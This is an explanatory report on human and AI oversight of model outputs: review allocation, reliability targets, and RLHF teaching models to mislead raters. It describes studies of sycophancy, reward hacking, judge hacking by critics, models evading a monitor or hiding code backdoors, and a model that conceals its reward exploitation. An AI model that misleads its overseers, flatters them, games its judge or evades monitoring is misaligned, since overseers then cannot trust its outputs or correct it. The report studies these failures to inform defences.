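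These results don't prove that the help caused the drop. The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed. For instance, 11 people judged all the household tasks without help, while 43 did so with subtasks.

"AI wrong" also refers to the answers the models gave on their own, not to the advice raters saw. The two could differ, especially on factual questions, where the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. On one question about a Danish film director, Gemini's own answer was right, but its subtasks led three raters to three different wrong names. The figures therefore show that people with help made more of the same errors as the AI, but they don't show how often people followed wrong advice.

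Shi and colleagues suggest either showing the person evidence without a verdict, which worked best in Jain's experiment, or collecting the person's judgement before showing any advice. With the second approach, a router could use the first judgement even if the person later changes it.

### Where a check is worth most

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority of a check should depend on how likely the output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would do and how much effort the review takes. The outputs most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to check, because a person may be unable to recognise the error, or the error may not matter much.

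One way to combine these is to multiply the chance of an error by the catch rate and the loss, then divide by the checking time. These numbers are invented:

| Output | Chance that it is wrong | Catch rate | Loss from a missed error | Time to check | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal argument, checked by a non-lawyer | 40% | 5% | $500 | 10 minutes | $1.00 |
| Unusual invoice | 10% | 60% | $200 | 3 minutes | $4.00 |
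| Court citation | 2% | 95% | $5,000 | 2 minutes | $47.50 |

Someone who checked the riskiest output first would start with the legal argument and save the least.

The evidence that such rankings work better in practice is still thin. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared ways of choosing which 5–50% of cases a human reader should review. One method estimated where the reader's input would improve the decision. Another considered the stakes of the decision but not the reader. The first method did better at every review rate in one setting and as well or better at most rates in a second. It had no consistent advantage in a third setting, which served as a negative control. *Risk Is Not Review Value* found that ranking by value and ranking by risk led to almost the same exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of outputs. Ranking by value did better on a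 second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

The same approach can apply to parts of an output. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, and refers the ones the AI is least certain about to a person. That person doesn't have to assess everything, but may still miss mistakes the AI is confident about.

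### Learning where people are needed

A company often doesn't know in advance which tasks its AI does badly. It could run a pilot study first, but that uses up some of the time available for checking. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method, TRD-UCB, that learns which tasks these are as the checking proceeds.

Their setting is a company that wants accurate averages, such as the average answer to each question in a customer survey. An AI predicts what customers would say, and the company pays for some real answers to correct the predictions. If it knew how difficult each question was, the best number of human answers for a question would be proportional to

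√(*w* × *A* / *k*)

where *w* is how important the question is and *k* is what one human answer costs. *A* measures how much human answers still vary after the AI's predictions have explained what they can. It is small if people mostly agree or if the AI predicts their answers well. The square root is there because each additional answer to the same question helps less than the one before.

TRD-UCB starts with a few answers to each question and estimates *A* from them. It then repeatedly buys an answer to the question with the largest expected improvement per dollar and updates its estimate. It uses a high estimate of *A* for questions with few answers, so that it doesn't buy too few answers to a hard question just because the first few happened to match the AI's predictions.

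In a real survey with 68 questions, the largest *A* was ten times the smallest. If the questions were equally important and their answers cost the same, the hardest question therefore needed about three times as many human answers as the easiest. Ye and colleagues matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers, which may not justify a more complicated procedure for many companies. The saving reached 22.7% on artificial data, where the AI's quality varied more between questions.

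A company could adapt the method to estimate the AI's error rate on each type of work, such as refunds, complaints and technical questions, and then concentrate its reviewers on the types where checking is worthwhile. This would be a more efficient version of random spot checks, although the method doesn't pick out individual bad outputs.

### How much review a target requires

An organisation may want to know how many outputs its staff must review to reach a certain level of reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for answering this and apply it to 16 AI agents that audit patients' medical records. In one kind of case, for example, the agent has to find out whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also states its confidence, and audits below a threshold go to a clinician. If *s* is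 the share of audits that the hospital accepts without review, *a* the accuracy of those audits and *h* the share of reviewed audits that the clinicians get right, then

reliability = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375, which is stricter than using the same data for both. An agent passed only if the statistical lower limit of its reliability was above the target. When the researchers chose thresholds that only just met a target on the first half, 46% passed on the second half. Aiming five percentage points higher raised that share to 95%.

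GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. But a reliability target of 76% required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so its unreviewed audits were right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

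The share of audits that a clinician must review to meet a single target can be misleading, because some agents use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, so its threshold could not be finely adjusted, and it met the target only when every audit went to a clinician. The stated confidence of some Gemini models was 100% in up to 73% of cases.

A bigger weakness is that no clinician reviewed anything in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed audits right (*h* = 90%). Jain's raters, who weren't specialists, got only 71.3% right on the sentences where the AI was least confident, even by majority vote. Clinicians reviewing medical records may do much better, but they would also see the agent's finished audit, which could sway them. The target would still be met if clinicians got at least 67.7% of the reviewed audits right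 with Sonnet 5, or 80.5% with GPT-5.4.

A hospital could measure *h* by giving its reviewers some audits whose right answers it already knows. It would also have to keep checking a random sample of the audits it accepts without review, because it would not otherwise notice a rise in confident errors.

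## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the person who checks it?

Training a model on people's approval makes it better at winning approval, which isn't always the same as being right. In the best-known experiment, people accepted more wrong answers from the model after this training, though flaws in the set-up probably exaggerated the effect. Adding an AI critic to the training has reduced a similar problem with AI judges, but critics can also learn to exploit the judge.

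### How approval becomes the target

Most of the experiments so far tested people on the outputs of a finished model. In RLHF, the raters' verdicts also change the model. If raters approve some wrong outputs, training rewards whatever those outputs have in common.

Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer, one right and plain, the other wrong and persuasive. At first, 90% of its answers are right. Raters approve 80% of the right answers, because some look too thin, and 90% of the wrong ones. Let *r* and *w* be these two approval rates, and assume that each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its approval rate. After *n* rounds,

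odds of a wrong answer = starting odds × (*w* / *r*)ⁿ

The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by 1.125.

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers that raters approve | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 20 | 46% | 85% | 42% |
| 40 | 7% | 89% | 15% |

Approval rises throughout training, so a developer who looked only at approval would think the model was improving. The raters are as careful as before, but their verdicts get worse because the model now mostly gives the kind of answer they misjudge.

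The result depends on whether raters approve right or wrong answers more often. If they approved 70% of the wrong answers, they would still make many mistakes, but fewer than 1% of the model's answers would be wrong after 20 rounds.

Real training is more complicated, partly because a model can also learn to get more answers right. But if a question is too hard for the model, it can only produce a wrong answer, persuasive or not. If raters even slightly prefer the persuasive ones, training rewards persuasion.

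### An experiment on people, and a dispute about it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs that solve difficult problems.

For the questions, the training reward came from two models that predicted human ratings. One had learned from ratings of similar answers, the other from chatbot users' general preferences. Programs earned the reward by passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

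Other people then judged outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
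| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. People tried at least as hard to check the outputs written after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training.

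Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this to the training set-up. The software cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The models that supplied the reward didn't see the passages at all. The question-answering model could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

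Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking, which here means earning more reward while getting worse at the real task. With the newer model and cut passages, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

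They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, a milder version of the same fault. They agree that the general risk is real, and say that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

We therefore can't use Wen's figures to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they show that the way a model is trained can make people worse at judging its outputs. The risk is probably greatest on questions too hard for both the model and the rater, which are the questions people most need help with.

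### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they already believe or want to hear. It can arise in the same way, except that the model wins approval by agreeing rather than by writing persuasively. Suppose a rater is right about 80% of questions and judges answers by whether they match her opinion. A model that always tells the truth gets her approval 80% of the time, while one that always agrees with her gets it every time.

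Wen and colleagues cite research showing that people approve flawed answers when they are sycophantic, assertive or long. Developers have trouble noticing when a model is just agreeing with the rater, because agreement looks like accuracy whenever the rater is right. It does harm when the rater is wrong and most needs to be corrected.

If the tenant tells a chatbot she is sure that her landlord missed a legal deadline, it may agree only because she said so. She could ask again in two new conversations, once without giving her opinion and once as if she were the landlord. If the answer about the deadline changes, she shouldn't rely on it, though a consistent answer could still be wrong.

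### Judge hacking

Critics and debaters are also AI models, so training can teach them to win the checker's approval too. Learning to exploit a judge's biases and systematic errors is called judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

A jury can outvote one judge's random mistake but not a mistake that most of its judges share, so Voudouris and colleagues suggest more diverse juries.

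A high average accuracy may not protect the judge, because debaters influence which small question the debate ends on. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of such questions, and a dishonest debater could steer the debate to any of 300 of them. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 300 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A debater who found that question would win. The question may be hard to find in a single debate, but training gives a debater many attempts to discover what works.

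### Training by debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had already shown that training debaters can help a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, examined what happens to the answers themselves over a long period of training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge:

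1. The model, as solver, writes a solution.
2. In the debate version, the same model, as critic, writes a short critique.
3. The judge decides eight times whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest.

The model trained in both roles, while the judge stayed the same. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

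Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. It didn't decline later with the critic, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would need luck to stop training at the best moment.

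The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions to compare, as developers often do with human raters. This led to reward hacking even sooner than showing the judge one solution at a time.

Debate worked only when critiques had a length limit. Without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

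The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. This critic improved only slowly, even though the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

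Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with unfounded criticisms.

A misled judge can still train a better solver, as the earlier example shows. Suppose a critic's attacks reduce the approval rate from 80% to 50% for right answers and from 90% to 40% for wrong ones. On the starting mix of answers, the share of correct verdicts falls from 73% to 51%, so anyone who relies on those verdicts is worse off. But the judge now approves right answers more often than wrong ones, so training makes the solver give right answers more often.

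*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three pairs of models where a critic helped, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

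### When the model outgrows its overseer

Further training may also widen the gap between a model and whoever checks it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the effect of this gap by having AI models play games. In each, a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

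chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is 1/11, or about 9%. Every model had one rating as Guard and one as Houdini in each of four games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposing answers.
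- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a story, and a third model decides what happens.

The researchers then worked out how these ratings changed with a model's general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They estimated that oversight of a model 400 points above its overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

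These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each step is easier than having the first model check the strongest one directly, but every step must succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

Debate's rate looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Still, the Debate results were encouraging in that more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, as one might expect when both debaters improve together. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the model hiding the fault more than it helped the reviewer. However, the stronger models were better only at producing faults that worked, not at hiding them.

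The exact percentages deserve little weight because the games are simple and the researchers told the models to play these roles instead of training them to evade oversight. Chatbot Arena scores also depend on human approval, so a model could gain points by being persuasive rather than capable.

### What carries over to people

Neither Kenton's nor Engels's experiments had human judges. The incentive should be the same with human judges, because the model is still rewarded for winning approval, but the effects may differ in size. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, so a person overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in different ways.

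A remedy that works for an AI judge may also fail to address a person's weaknesses. The word limit dealt with the AI judge's preference for long critiques, but Liu and colleagues found that presentation style can sway people in other ways. However, debate helped the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, while most of the AI judges gained little or nothing.

People are too slow to judge every output in a long training run, so an AI usually has to do it for them. A developer can also replace an AI overseer with a newer model, while human overseers don't improve with each model release. In nested oversight, where each model oversees a stronger one, a person would probably check only the first and weakest model directly and would have to trust the rest.

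### Possible defences

Bringing in new raters stops a model from adapting further to the habits of the same people, but it doesn't help much with weaknesses that most people share. Wen and colleagues' models still misled evaluators who had played no part in training them. New raters might help more if they know different things or check in a different way, but Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different abilities.

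A developer could also have experts audit a sample of outputs without a tight time limit, and keep their verdicts out of training. If approval rises but the experts find no improvement, training has gone wrong. Wen and colleagues detected the problem in essentially this way, using reference answers instead of experts.

Such audits can take a lot of expert time. A developer would need about 110 wrong outputs from before the training and 110 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one from 29.6% to 47.9% at the usual significance level. If one output in ten is wrong, experts would have to check about 2,200 outputs to find them.

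Experts can also investigate the model itself. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released an open-source copy of a model that exploits biases in the reward used for RLHF and hides this. Four human teams had investigated the original, and others can now use the copy to test auditing methods.

A method that detects deliberately planted problems may miss ones that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that reads a model's internal activity. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained in the ordinary way to win approval.

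The best-supported defence is to reward measurable results, including ones that become known only later. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. In Kenton's experiment, training on the right answers also gave the highest accuracy.

But the measurement has to be good. Wen's main experiment also rewarded programs for a measured result, passing two simple tests, which turned out to be a poor substitute for being correct. The legibility experiment showed that training only for right answers can also make those answers harder for people to check. For many tasks, the result comes late or depends on more than the AI's output. A court might take months to decide the tenant's case, and she could lose for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's summary.

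A developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only for measurement. Because Kenton and colleagues kept the right answers out of training, they could see that accuracy was not keeping up with the rising reward.

A held-back check gradually loses its value if the developer retrains the model whenever it fails. Suppose a check wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time, and the developer keeps producing bad models and discarding the ones that fail. The chance that at least one of ten passes is

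1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A developer who retrains a model several times until it passes a check has selected for passing that check, even though the model never trained on it. The developer would therefore need a new check for the final decision.
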